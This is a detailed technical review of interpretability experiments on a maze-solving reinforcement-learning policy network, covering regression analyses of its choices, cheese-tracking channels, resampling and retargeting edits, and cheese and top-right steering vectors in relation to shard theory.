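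The 5×5 row also shows the effect of multicollinearity. In the main analysis, the coefficients for path and visual distance to the cheese were −0.577 and −0.516. In this smaller sample they are −0.348 and −0.745. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The data determine the combined effect of the two distances quite well, but the split between them depends on which mazes are in the sample. When two features are nearly interchangeable, an $\ell_1$ penalty often keeps one and sets the other's coefficient to zero, so the zeros in the table don't prove that visual distance has no effect in those networks.

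Turner later said the main thing he would change about the first post was its presentation of the visual-distance effect as a headline result. The team called its evidence for this effect weak and its evidence for the other two strong. The paper's main text still concludes that visual proximity to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but the appendix is more cautious, and the evidence supports that caution. The effect is likely enough to be worth testing again, but an argument for shard theory shouldn't depend on it.

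Even if the effect is real, it may have a more mundane explanation. A convolutional network can easily detect that two things are close together in the image, but counting the steps between them requires tracing a winding corridor. The network might use visual distance as a rough estimate of path distance, in which case the effect would come from errors in that estimate.

### A result that went the wrong way

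The fourth feature in the first post, the distance from the decision square to the top-right region, deserves more attention than the team gave it. Mini and colleagues expected the mouse to take the cheese less often when this distance was large, because such situations are less like the ones where the network earned its rewards. The coefficient was positive, meaning the mouse took the cheese more often. They wrote that this confused them and guessed that their statistical model was too simple. In their follow-up analysis, they dismissed the effect as an artefact.

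In the main dataset, the path distance from the cheese to the top-right square behaves in a similar way. Used alone, it has a negative coefficient, but with all six features its coefficient is +1.142. The team distrusted any feature that switched sign like this and saw no intuitive mechanism behind it. There is one, however, and it follows from the shape of the mazes. Because they have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so

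$$d_{\text{path}}(\text{cheese, corner}) = d_{\text{path}}(\text{cheese, decision square}) + d_{\text{path}}(\text{decision square, corner}).$$

If a regression already includes the distance from the decision square to the cheese, the only new information in the total path length from cheese to corner is the distance from the decision square to the corner. The positive coefficient then means that, at a given distance to the cheese, the mouse is more likely to take it when the corner is farther away, as one would expect if the corner's pull weakens with distance. Used alone, the total path length has a negative coefficient because a long path from cheese to corner often means that the cheese is far from the decision square or the top right.

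The team's figures fit this reading. When it added the path distance from cheese to corner to the three trusted features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, a gain more than twice what visual distance to the cheese contributes. When it also added the visual distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, that feature received a coefficient of 1.239 and the coefficient for path distance fell from 1.099 to 0.038, as it would if both features measured how far away the corner was.

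So the distance to the corner probably influences the choice too. Shard theory can accommodate this, since a corner shard could be more active near the corner, but the team had used the theory to predict the opposite effect. Moving the decision square away from the corner makes the situation less like training for both supposed shards, and the theory doesn't determine which should weaken more. Because the theory is compatible with either effect, the observed one provides little support for it.

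### Editing the maze

Correlations in random mazes can't establish that a feature influences the network. For example, only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, and maze size was not among the eleven features. One team member's plot showed that the mouse almost always found cheese inside the 5×5 region and less often farther away, but he noted that this was not direct evidence of causation either.

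Editing a maze by hand gives more convincing evidence. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes with the decision square, the cheese and the corner in the same places, so every visual distance is the same. The walls differ, making the path from the decision square to the cheese much longer in the second maze, and there the mouse is far less likely to head towards the cheese. The team reports that such edits reliably had this effect.

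These edits also address an objection to the regressions, which count arrivals at the cheese. A mouse that moves at random will reach distant cheese less often because it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose it takes the correct branch 95% of the time at every later junction and never turns back from a mistake. It will get through five junctions 77% of the time but through fifteen only 46% of the time, even if it is equally drawn to the cheese in both cases. In the edited mazes, the team measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese at the decision square, before such errors could build up. Path length therefore influences the decision, but it is uncertain how strongly, because the coefficient of −0.577 also includes the effect of accumulated errors.

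The team had similar, though informal, success with edits that changed the cheese's distance from the corner. Visual distance to the cheese was harder to isolate, because changing it requires moving the cheese or the decision square and then rebuilding the corridors to keep the path the same length, and the move can easily change the distance to the corner too. The results were mixed and hard to interpret. The team thought the effect might be clearer in the network's scores for each action near the decision square than in counts of arrivals, but it had not collected those statistics.

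### Cheese in an empty maze

A participant in a course on AI alignment later studied the same network in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the arrows pointed clearly towards the top right only near the edges and corners, and had no consistent direction in the middle. When the student added cheese in different places, it strongly changed the arrows around it each time but barely changed those far away.

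The student tested one possible explanation, that the network loses track of distant cheese, by training probes on the activations of layers throughout the network. The data covered all positions of mouse and cheese in the empty maze, with cheese present in half the cases. Given enough activations, the probes detected the cheese almost perfectly in nearly every layer, and with 90% accuracy even in the final scores for the actions. The student had wrongly expected the later layers to lose this information when the mouse was far from the cheese.

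A single activation was enough to detect the cheese at the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, about halfway through the network. At the first layer tested after the image, detecting it took more than 100 activations. The distance between mouse and cheese also became readable at the halfway layer, where a probe using 10,000 activations accounted for 98% of the variation in that distance. Far fewer activations were enough in the next block.

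The student also measured how much adding cheese changed each layer's activations as the mouse moved diagonally away from it. In the early layers, the change was about the same at every distance. From the third block onwards, it was larger when the mouse was near the cheese, most of all in the fully connected layer, and much smaller by about four diagonal squares away.

This is good evidence of contextual activation in a simple sense. The cheese remains in view and detectable inside the network, but its effect on the next move depends on where the mouse is. Adding cheese to an otherwise identical image is an intervention, so we can tell that the cheese causes the difference in the arrows. The probes are weaker evidence, because the raw image already contains the cheese and a probe can find information that the network never uses.

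The study doesn't help settle the dispute over visual distance, although the student thought it supported the team's finding. In a maze without walls, the path distance is the number of squares across plus the number up or down, which is never more than about 1.4 times the visual distance, so the two are even harder to tell apart than in a normal maze. An open floor is also unlike anything in the network's training, where even the smallest mazes had corridors. The effect's short range may be specific to open floors, since in ordinary mazes the mouse often heads for cheese much farther away.

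The student and Turner's team also disagree about how the influence fades. The student describes an abrupt change near the cheese, while Turner's team concluded that the effect of distance was fairly smooth. Logistic regression can't show who is right, because it fits a smooth curve whether or not the network behaves that way.

### From context to separate influences

Mini and colleagues take the success of their predictions as evidence that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The first half of that inference, from predictability to dependence on context, is sound. The second half, from context to several goals, needs more than these data. Suppose that the network contains a cheese influence and a corner influence, and that each gives a score to the branch it favours, as in the toy model of the baby and the juice. If $x$ stands for the layout of the maze, the odds at the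 decision square are then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_{\text{cheese}}(x) - s_{\text{corner}}(x).$$

The mouse's choices show only the difference between the cheese score and the corner score. When the cheese is farther from the corner and the mouse takes it less often, the cheese score may have fallen or the corner score may have risen. In their first post, Mini and colleagues described this case as a cheese shard that is less strongly activated, which is one possible interpretation. The network might also produce the same statistics without two scores, by making a single calculation from the whole layout. Even one fixed goal might produce similar odds if it gave the right values to different outcomes. The regressions also count every run that misses the cheese as the same result, whether the mouse ended in the corner or at one of its unexplained resting places.

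Removing the cheese is somewhat more informative, because the remaining arrows show what the network does without it. But adding the cheese back changes the image that the whole network processes, so it could alter the pull of the corner as well as adding its own. Testing whether the two pulls are separate requires changing one inside the network and checking whether the other stays the same.

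## What do the eleven cheese-tracking channels do?

Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels at the halfway layer of the 5×5 network track the cheese. The channels' positive activations lie where the cheese is and move when it moves. By editing these channels, the team could weaken the mouse's attraction to the cheese or send the mouse somewhere else.

### Finding the channels

The search started from the cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Peli looked through the channels that the cheese affected and noticed channel 55. Its activations were positive (around 0.6) in the part of the grid corresponding to the cheese's position and mostly negative (around −0.2) elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese left, the positive patch moved left too. Peli and Turner then went through all 128 channels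 by eye and picked out eleven that followed the cheese: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

The movement is expected in a convolutional network. These channels are unusual because their positive values mark the cheese and little else. The team chose them by eye, without a numerical threshold, so someone else might have chosen nine channels or fifteen. Visual inspection could also miss a channel that carries the cheese's position less obviously, for example as a slight dip among large values.

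Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same collection. At an earlier layer, they found several channels that activated near the mouse but none that activated only at the cheese. The probes in the empty-maze study could detect the cheese at nearly every layer, so the cheese's position is probably spread over many channels at this earlier layer. At the layer with channel 55, Trim and Grayston treated each of the 256 grid positions as a point with 128 coordinates and clustered the points. Most points fell into one large cluster, and each remaining point formed its own cluster. This result doesn't contradict the team's finding, since comparing positions across all 128 channels at once could easily miss a pattern in eleven of them. But it does show that most of what the layer computes is still unexplained.

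Peli next set every activation in channel 55 to zero and compared the vector fields of dozens of mazes before and after. The mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and Peli saw no other effect. One would expect this selective change if cheese-seeking were separate from the rest of the network's behaviour. The test is weak, though, because an edit that barely affects cheese-seeking might also disturb other behaviour too little to notice by eye. The effect on cheese-seeking may be small because the other ten channels still carry the cheese's position.

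### Swapping in activations from another maze

Zeroing a channel shows that the network uses it, but not what information the network takes from it. For instance, channel 55 might also carry information about the walls near the cheese. Mini and colleagues investigated this by resampling, which means replacing some activations with those the network computes for a different maze. They took the idea from causal scrubbing, a method based on the premise that if part of a network matters only because of one feature of the input, scrambling all the other features that reach that part should not change the output.

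Their hypothesis was that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image. The other 117 channels could depend on anything in the image, and the later layers would compute the action from both groups. The basic test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a maze with the mouse on each open square in turn, and record the action probabilities.
2. Generate a donor maze with different walls but with cheese at the same position in the image. Run the network on it and store the activations of the eleven channels.
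3. Return to the first maze. For each position of the mouse, run the network up to the halfway layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored activations, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.
4. Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
5. Repeat the procedure with a donor maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is right, swapping in activations from a donor maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, because they will match the ones they replace. Activations from a donor maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act more as if the cheese were in that other place.

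In many single mazes, the results roughly matched the hypothesis. When the donor maze had cheese in the same place, the vector field looked almost identical to the original. When the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went there. When it was at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. The mouse often ignores real cheese in such places too, so this failure doesn't refute the hypothesis.

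Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square 40% of the time when the donor's cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that much of what the later layers take from these channels is the cheese's position. The 11% shows that they also take other information, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

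The 40% figure is harder to judge. We wouldn't expect 100%, since a fork has only a few branches and the donor's cheese may lie down the one the mouse already favoured. But the figure includes every change of action, whether or not the new action leads towards the donor's cheese. The team also gives no such figure for other channels, so we can't tell how often resampling eleven random channels would change the decision.

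### The weaker result over 30 mazes

A second measurement did include random channels. For each of 30 mazes, the team calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities on every open square, then averaged the results. They measured the change as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the mouse's probability of going left falls from 60% to 40% and its probability of going up rises from 40% to 60%, the distance is 20%.

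| Channels resampled | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. Turner still found the numbers somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. If the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position, the 0.88% figure would be zero. Instead, it is 70% as large as the figure for a random cheese position, and larger than either figure for the random channels, about which the team had made no claim.

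Mini and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that they may have selected channels that strongly affect behaviour in general, so any interference with them does more damage. They compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they picked at random. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18% with the same cheese position and 0.31% with a different one, while both figures for channel 52 were 0.06%. This helps explain why the cheese-tracking channels have higher figures than the random ones, but not why the same-cheese figure is far above zero, because replacing an activation with an equal one has no effect, however influential the channel is.

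The other explanation is that an average over all squares can hide the changes that matter. In a maze with 100 open squares, if resampling shifts the probabilities by 60 percentage points at two forks and nowhere else, the average change is 1.2 points, and the mouse may end up in a completely different place. If it shifts them by 1.2 points on every square, the average is the same but the mouse will nearly always take its old route. A reader suggested that Mini and colleagues compare where the mouse would spend its time in the long run, which would give more weight to a changed decision at a fork. The results at decision squares, where the contrast is 40% to 11%, support this second explanation.

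Some of the unexplained effect may come from the walls around the cheese. By the halfway layer, each activation depends on a fair-sized area of the image, and a donor maze with cheese in the same place has different corridors in that area. Some of the effect may also come from the mouse's position, because the stored activations come from a single run on the donor maze and stay fixed while the mouse moves around the first maze. Any information they carry about where the mouse is will be wrong.

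It is also unclear whether the channels shared a donor maze. The paper describes generating new donor mazes for each channel, but the team's earlier write-up describes one donor for all eleven. With separate donors, the channels in the random-cheese condition could mark as many as eleven places at once. Their effects might then partly cancel, in which case 1.26% would underestimate the effect the channels can have when they all mark the same place.

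### Steering the mouse with one activation

Turner guessed that if he moved the positive values in channel 55, the mouse would follow. He tried it before writing down a prediction, so this result, unlike some of the others, can't be checked against one. The edit sets one activation in the channel to +5.5 and leaves the layer's other 32,767 unchanged. The later layers then compute the action as usual, and the program repeats the edit at every step. The team calls this retargeting because the mouse often walks to the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited activation, even when there is cheese elsewhere.

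The value of +5.5 is about nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese. The team chose it by trying a range of strengths on only one maze, the one with random seed 0. Such a large value shows how the later layers can respond to this channel, but it may exaggerate how much the channel contributes when the mouse is pursuing real cheese.

In a variation, the team replaced the whole channel with values of about −0.2, except for one large positive value at the target. The mouse responded in almost the same way, apart from a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, whose positive patch the edit had erased. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little, partly because the next residual block starts with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Negative values can get past the ReLU only because the block also adds its input back to its output.

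Retargeting also bears on the criterion of outcome-directed effect, because the edit marks a place in the maze without specifying which way to move. When the edit works, the mouse follows the corridors to that place, and a route to a target on the left may begin with several steps to the right. A tendency to make one particular movement couldn't produce such routes. So the later layers can turn a marked position into a suitable series of moves, whether that position is a goal or only a place where the network detects cheese.

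The mouse still finds its way through the maze when the channels disagree. If there is real cheese in the maze, editing channel 55 alone makes it mark one place while the other ten channels mark another. Mini and colleagues point out that this could have wrecked the mouse's navigation, for example if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top-right corner was. The mouse's success suggests that the later layers can weigh conflicting signals against each other.

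### Measuring how well retargeting works

To compare edits, the team needed a score for how strongly the policy favours the route to a chosen square. The probability of following the whole route is a poor choice because it shrinks with every extra step, so distant squares would always score badly. Mini and colleagues therefore used what they call the normalized path probability:

$$\text{normalized path probability} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_t)^{1/t}.$$

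Here $t$ is the number of steps on the only direct path from the start to the target, and $p_1, \dots, p_t$ are the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct move at each step. The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a path has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of making all three moves is 0.36, and the normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.71 at every step scores 0.71 on a path of any length.

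The team removed the cheese, edited the activations to target each open square in turn, and averaged the scores across squares. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels at a strength of +1.0 each.

These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates for the whole path. If a target is 20 steps away and the score is 0.695, the probability that the mouse follows the direct path without error is $0.695^{20}$, or about 0.07%. With a score of 0.647, it is about 0.02%. The improvement from editing all eleven channels is therefore larger than it seems, since it makes a perfect 20-step run about four times as likely, but such a run remains very rare.

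The probability of a perfect run also differs from the success rate. A mouse that stands still 30% of the time and otherwise always makes the correct move scores 0.70. Its chance of a perfect 20-step run is about 0.08%, yet it is certain to arrive eventually. A second mouse that never hesitates but takes the correct branch at one crucial fork only 1% of the time scores higher over 20 steps, at $0.01^{1/20}$, or about 0.79, but it almost never reaches the target by the direct path.

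Averaging over squares also hides how much their scores differ. An average of 0.695 could mean that every square scores 0.695, or that half score 0.99 and half score 0.40. In the second case, if all the targets were 20 steps away, the mouse would make a perfect run to the easy ones 82% of the time and almost never to the hard ones. The scores help rank edits and show which squares are easier to target, but someone would have to run the edited policy many times and count arrivals to learn how often retargeting succeeds.

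### Where retargeting fails

The hard squares are mostly those far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this in 100 mazes by editing seven of the channels, which they call the effective ones. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on the path and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it. For the most distant targets, it levelled off at around 0.2, the score of a mouse that chooses among its five actions with equal probability. The edit still raised the score above the unedited policy's at every distance, so it had some effect even where it was too weak to bring the mouse to the target. Scores were also lower in larger mazes.

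A reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. A team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would work 50% of the time for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but had not measured either rate. These guesses are the closest Mini and colleagues come to giving a success rate for retargeting.

In the regressions, the mouse reached the cheese less often when the cheese was far from the corner, possibly because the network registers distant cheese more weakly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the retargeting edit has the same strength wherever the target is, and its effect still depends on the target's location. At least part of the contextual activation must therefore arise after the halfway layer, where the network combines the marked position with everything else that influences the mouse. This fits the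 empty-maze study, in which the effect of cheese on the activations began to depend on the mouse's distance only from the third block onwards.

When Mini and colleagues moved the real cheese to each square in turn and left the activations alone, the scores were higher than with any of the edits, including the eleven-channel one. They infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. That is likely, given how the team found the channels, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Real cheese produces a patch of positive values in each channel, with a particular shape and a natural strength that may differ between channels. The edit sets just one activation in every channel to +1.0. Even if cheese affected the mouse only through the eleven channels, this crude imitation could work less well than real cheese.

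A fairer test would copy the natural activations of the eleven channels from a run with cheese at the target into a run of the same maze without cheese. If the mouse then sought the target less strongly than it seeks real cheese, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels. The team's resampling experiments are similar, but they take activations from a different maze and leave the original cheese in place, so the other channels may still draw the mouse to that cheese.

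*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) also supports the view that the relevant information is widely spread. It examines the network's last convolutional layer, just before the network combines information from the whole image, and compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121 of that layer (which has its own numbering) was very active when the way to the cheese was up, and channel 73 was very active when it was to the right. Setting the 16 channels that seemed most important in this comparison to zero changed the arrows a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The study notes that this edit was rough, since some of those channels are never close to zero in normal operation.

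### Are the channels separate subshards?

Turner's team also concludes from the differences between the channels that a shard consists of smaller circuits, which it calls subshards, and that researchers can activate or edit each one separately. Its main example is the contrast between channels 55 and 42. Setting an activation to a high value had much the same effect in channel 88 as in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect seemed confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. He used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output by increasing it gradually and adding up the effects.

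In a discussion with readers of the first post, Mini and colleagues described the channels as perceptual gates. On this view, several channels carry the cheese's position, and each starts a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. One circuit might have the most influence when the cheese is near the corner, and another when it is near the mouse. If this view is right, the context dependence in the mouse's behaviour corresponds to different circuits in the network.

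The evidence for this is thin. The team said at the time that it didn't know when channel 42 strongly steers the mouse, and it published no measurements comparing the two channels across many mazes. Channel 42 is also missing from the seven "effective" channels. It may be a weaker version of channel 55 whose effect shows only where the mouse is easy to steer, mainly near the path to the top-right corner. Ruling this out would require finding situations where editing channel 42 changes the mouse's decision and editing channel 55 does not, and others where the reverse is true. The similarity between channels 55 and 88 looks more like duplication than a division of labour.

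Researchers can edit any activation in any network, so being able to edit two channels separately doesn't show that they are separate influences. That claim has substance only if each channel affects the mouse under its own conditions. It would support shard theory more directly if those conditions matched particular kinds of rewarded situations in training. An effect confined to the top-right corner would be one such match, since large training mazes always had their cheese there, but the team hasn't established that channel 42 works this way.

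It is also unclear how long any separation between the cheese and corner influences lasts as signals pass through the network. In large mazes with cheese outside the training region, when channel 121 of the last convolutional layer was highly active, the mouse moved up 95% of the time, though this usually led it away from the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes that such channels push for a direction, sometimes because the cheese lies that way and sometimes because the corner does, and that the network adds up the pushes. Altering the values of channel 121 raised the share of runs that reached cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15×15 mazes from 40% to 52%. A reader saw shard theory in this account, with several circuits influencing the choice of action, and the post's author agreed but said the theory had not come to mind while writing.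 The finding also makes the theory harder to apply, because a channel that pushes the mouse up towards either target belongs to neither a cheese shard nor a corner shard. If the two influences are separate at the halfway layer, they have at least partly merged by the last convolutional layer.

Nobody has traced how the maze network turns a marked position in channel 55 into a push in channel 121. Researchers have got further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) identifies channels in which high activation at a location means that a box there will move in the direction that channel represents. It also explains how the weights between those channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares. A comparable account of the maze network would show whether channels 42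 and 55 feed the same computation or different ones.

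## What happens when the cheese vector is subtracted or the top-right vector is added?

Retargeting changes one activation in each of a few channels. Mini and colleagues also edited the whole halfway layer by adding or subtracting a list of 32,768 numbers, one for each activation. Subtracting one list, the cheese vector, makes the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Adding another, the top-right vector, often draws it to the top-right corner. If the network contains a cheese shard and a corner shard, edits like these might weaken or strengthen one without changing the other.

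### Subtracting the cheese vector

To compute the cheese vector for a maze, the team puts the mouse on its start square, runs the network with and without the cheese, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. Suppose the layer has only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). The mouse then walks to another part of the maze, where the activations with the cheese in view are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the later layers compute the action from these values.

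In symbols, let $A(c, p)$ be the activations with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$, let $A(\varnothing, p)$ be the activations without cheese, and let $s$ be the start square. The cheese vector $v$ and the edited activations $A'$ are

$$v = A(c, s) - A(\varnothing, s), \qquad A'(c, p) = A(c, p) + \alpha v.$$

Subtracting the vector means setting $\alpha$ to −1, and adding it means setting $\alpha$ to +1. Mini and colleagues looked for a better value, but other values made no appreciable difference. They computed $v$ once for each maze, with the mouse at the start, and used the same vector wherever the mouse went.

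Subtracting the cheese vector was the first edit to the network that the team tried. Over 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that it cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, while the probability of doing something else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. Cheese-seeking increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Setting channel 55 to zero had weakened the attraction to the cheese only slightly. Subtracting the cheese vector has a much larger effect, presumably because the vector covers every channel that the cheese affects, including any that the team missed when inspecting them by eye.

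### Controls and transfer

To check whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from pursuing the cheese, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same layer. The arrows became short and scattered, and the mouse no longer had a coherent route to anywhere. So the cheese vector's effect depends on its content as well as its size. However, the control may have been harsher than the edit. The cheese vector is zero wherever the cheese has no effect, while random numbers spread over the whole layer would also disturb the signals about distant walls and about the mouse. Shuffling the vector's values within the area that the cheese affects would have been a closer comparison.

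Two results counted against the team's initial hypothesis that the cheese vector represented a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding the vector should have made the mouse more strongly drawn to the cheese, but it did almost nothing. The vector from one maze should also have worked in others, but subtracting the vector for the maze with random seed 0 had no effect in the maze with seed 3.

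Peli suggested that the vector instead carries a signal about cheese at one particular place in the image, and that subtracting the vector cancels this signal. If so, a vector should transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place. Seeds 0 and 795 have different walls but the same cheese position, and subtracting the vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795. This example is less impressive because the mouse was only weakly attracted to that cheese already. The team found that transfer often works when the two cheese positions differ by up to two squares in each direction, and usually fails beyond that.

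The two-square tolerance is about what one would expect from the layer's resolution. Each activation covers roughly one and a half squares, so moving the cheese by two squares shifts its traces by only one or two positions on the 16×16 grid, and the old and new traces still mostly overlap.

### Does the subtraction simply delete the cheese?

There is an obvious objection to making much of the cheese vector. When the mouse is on the start square, subtracting the vector gives

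$$A(c, s) - \big[A(c, s) - A(\varnothing, s)\big] = A(\varnothing, s),$$

which is what the network computes when the maze has no cheese. The edit would then be a roundabout way of deleting the cheese from the image. Mini and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They answered that they apply the vector at other squares too, where the terms no longer cancel.

A reader of the first post pointed out that subtracting a cheese vector from the pixels would trivially remove the cheese from the picture. The reader expected subtraction to have a similar effect at later layers where the network was still mostly decoding the image, but suggested that it would stop working once the network began planning its moves.

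The convolutional structure shows how far this objection goes. The following derivation is not in the team's publications, but it uses only the architecture that they describe. Each activation at the halfway layer depends on a limited area of the image. Moving the mouse from $s$ to $p$ changes the image at those two squares and nowhere else. Any activation $i$ therefore falls into one of three groups:

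- **The cheese does not affect it.** The activation has the same value with and without cheese, so its entry in the cheese vector is zero. Subtraction leaves it unchanged, at the value it would have without cheese.
- **The cheese affects it, but the mouse does not affect it from either square.** Then $A_i(c, p) = A_i(c, s)$ and $A_i(\varnothing, p) = A_i(\varnothing, s)$. Subtraction gives $A_i(c, p) - A_i(c, s) + A_i(\varnothing, s) = A_i(\varnothing, p)$, which is again exactly the value without cheese.
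- **The cheese affects it, and so does the mouse from at least one of the two squares.** Here the result can differ from the value without cheese. The error is

$$\big[A_i(c, p) - A_i(\varnothing, p)\big] - \big[A_i(c, s) - A_i(\varnothing, s)\big],$$

the cheese's effect with the mouse at its present square minus the cheese's effect with the mouse at the start.

If the third group is empty, the edited layer is identical to the layer in a maze without cheese. Later layers receive all their information through this layer, so the action probabilities are identical too.

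For example, suppose that when the mouse is at the start, an activation near the cheese is 0.6 with cheese and −0.2 without it. Its entry in the cheese vector is 0.8. As long as the mouse stays too far away to affect the activation, it remains 0.6, and subtracting 0.8 gives −0.2, the value without cheese. If the mouse comes close and lowers the activation to 0.3 with cheese and −0.3 without it, subtracting 0.8 gives −0.5 instead of −0.3.

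How often the third group is empty depends on how far the effects of the cheese and the mouse spread. According to Mini and colleagues, cheese in the middle of the image can affect at most 10×10 of the 16×16 positions in a channel. The mouse also occupies one square, so its effects should spread about as far. Sixteen positions cover 25 squares, so two 10×10 blocks are completely separate only if the mouse and the cheese are about 16 squares apart, either across or up. The cheese must also be that far from the start square. In mazes of 15×15 squares or smaller, the blocks always overlap somewhat, so Mini and colleagues are right that the subtraction isn't always trivial.

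Even so, most of the edited layer can be exactly what it would be without cheese. If the mouse is eight squares to the right of the cheese and eight squares above it, in a maze where the start is far from the cheese, the block of positions the mouse affects and the block the cheese affects share about 5×5 positions. The other 231 of the 256 positions in each channel have exactly their no-cheese values. The 25 shared positions may be nearly right as well. Up to this layer, the network consists of linear operations, ReLUs and pooling. The effects of the mouse and the cheese add up exactly through the linear operations, so an error can arise only where a ReLU or pooling patch that both affect behaves differently across four cases: with or without the cheese, and with the mouse at the start or at its present square. A ReLU behaves differently if it passes its input on in some cases and outputs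 zero in others. A pooling patch does so if it takes its largest value from different positions.

Mini and colleagues' comparisons are consistent with this. Subtracting the cheese vector had practically the same effect on the mouse's behavior as removing the cheese in the mazes with seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze with seed 7. That maze has only 5×5 squares, so the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese in either direction, and it also affects roughly half or more of the positions that the cheese affects. A single small maze can't confirm the explanation. A better test would compare the two conditions in many mazes and check whether the differences grow with the overlap.

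The derivation is harder to reconcile with the results at other layers. The team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and chose the halfway layer because the result there looked interesting. Turner later recalled that no other layer gave good results, though he hadn't checked recently. If the derivation is right, the subtraction should imitate a maze without cheese even better in earlier layers, because the effects of the mouse and the cheese spread less far there and so overlap less. Some of the layers he tried may have been inside residual blocks, where the block's input goes around the edit and still carries the cheese's signal, which could explain the poor results. The output of the first IMPALA block has no such bypass, so the prediction would be easy to test there.

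If the derivation is right, the fall from 0.81 to 0.03 mostly reflects what the mouse does when there is no cheese, which is to head competently for the top right. The team could also have learned this by removing the cheese from the image. Transfer between mazes is more informative because the derivation doesn't guarantee it. Seeds 0 and 795 have different walls around the cheese, which could have changed the cheese's effect on the layer. The successful transfer suggests that this effect depends mainly on where the cheese is, which agrees with the resampling experiments.

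### Adding the top-right vector

Turner hoped that similar edits would work in language models. A member of the team objected that if the method were so good, it should have produced more than one vector in the maze. Turner had looked for others in January 2023 and found none. He gave his next idea a 30% chance of working, and it produced the top-right vector after several failures. Researchers soon applied the method to language models, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes adding a scaled steering vector to a hidden layer as the typical approach.

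Peli had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when the highest and rightmost square it can reach is closer to the maze's top-right corner. So Turner opened a path to that corner in a maze. He ran the network on the altered maze and on the original, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in its usual place both times. The top-right vector is the activations for the altered maze minus those for the original. In his experience, the vector works only if the open corner is connected to the rest of the maze.

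The formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues has the subtraction the other way round, and it also leaves the cheese out of the altered maze. If $m$ is the original maze and $m'$ the altered one, with the mouse at the start in both, the formula amounts to

$$A(m, c) - A(m', \varnothing) = -\big[A(m', c) - A(m, c)\big] + \big[A(m', c) - A(m', \varnothing)\big].$$

Adding the right-hand side of the formula would subtract the top-right vector and add a cheese vector, and the team found that each of those does almost nothing. The formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake. The paper's appendix and Turner's earlier post both define the vector as altered minus original.

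When the top-right vector is added in the maze with seed 0, the mouse goes all the way to the top-right corner instead of settling far below it. Turner found a similar effect in the maze with seed 22, where the mouse had been heading for a dead end, and a strong increase in corner-seeking with seed 2. The vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes, and it had none in the maze with seed 1, which has only 3×3 squares. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely at the decision square to take the branch to the corner.

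Turner also tried adding different multiples of the vector in the maze with seed 0:

| Multiple | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| −1 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the rightmost column |
| 10 | Mostly as before the edit, but more likely to go up in the rightmost column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left everywhere |

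Turner wrote that adding half the vector gives a little extra attraction, and adding one or two times the vector gives more. The table supports this only up to about one times the vector. Beyond that the effect stops growing, and at 20 times the mouse no longer behaves sensibly.

The derivation for the cheese vector applies here as well, with the altered walls in place of the cheese. Let $w$ be the top-right vector. If the mouse and the altered walls affect no activations in common, either from the start square or from the mouse's present square, then

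$$A(m, p) + w = A(m', p).$$

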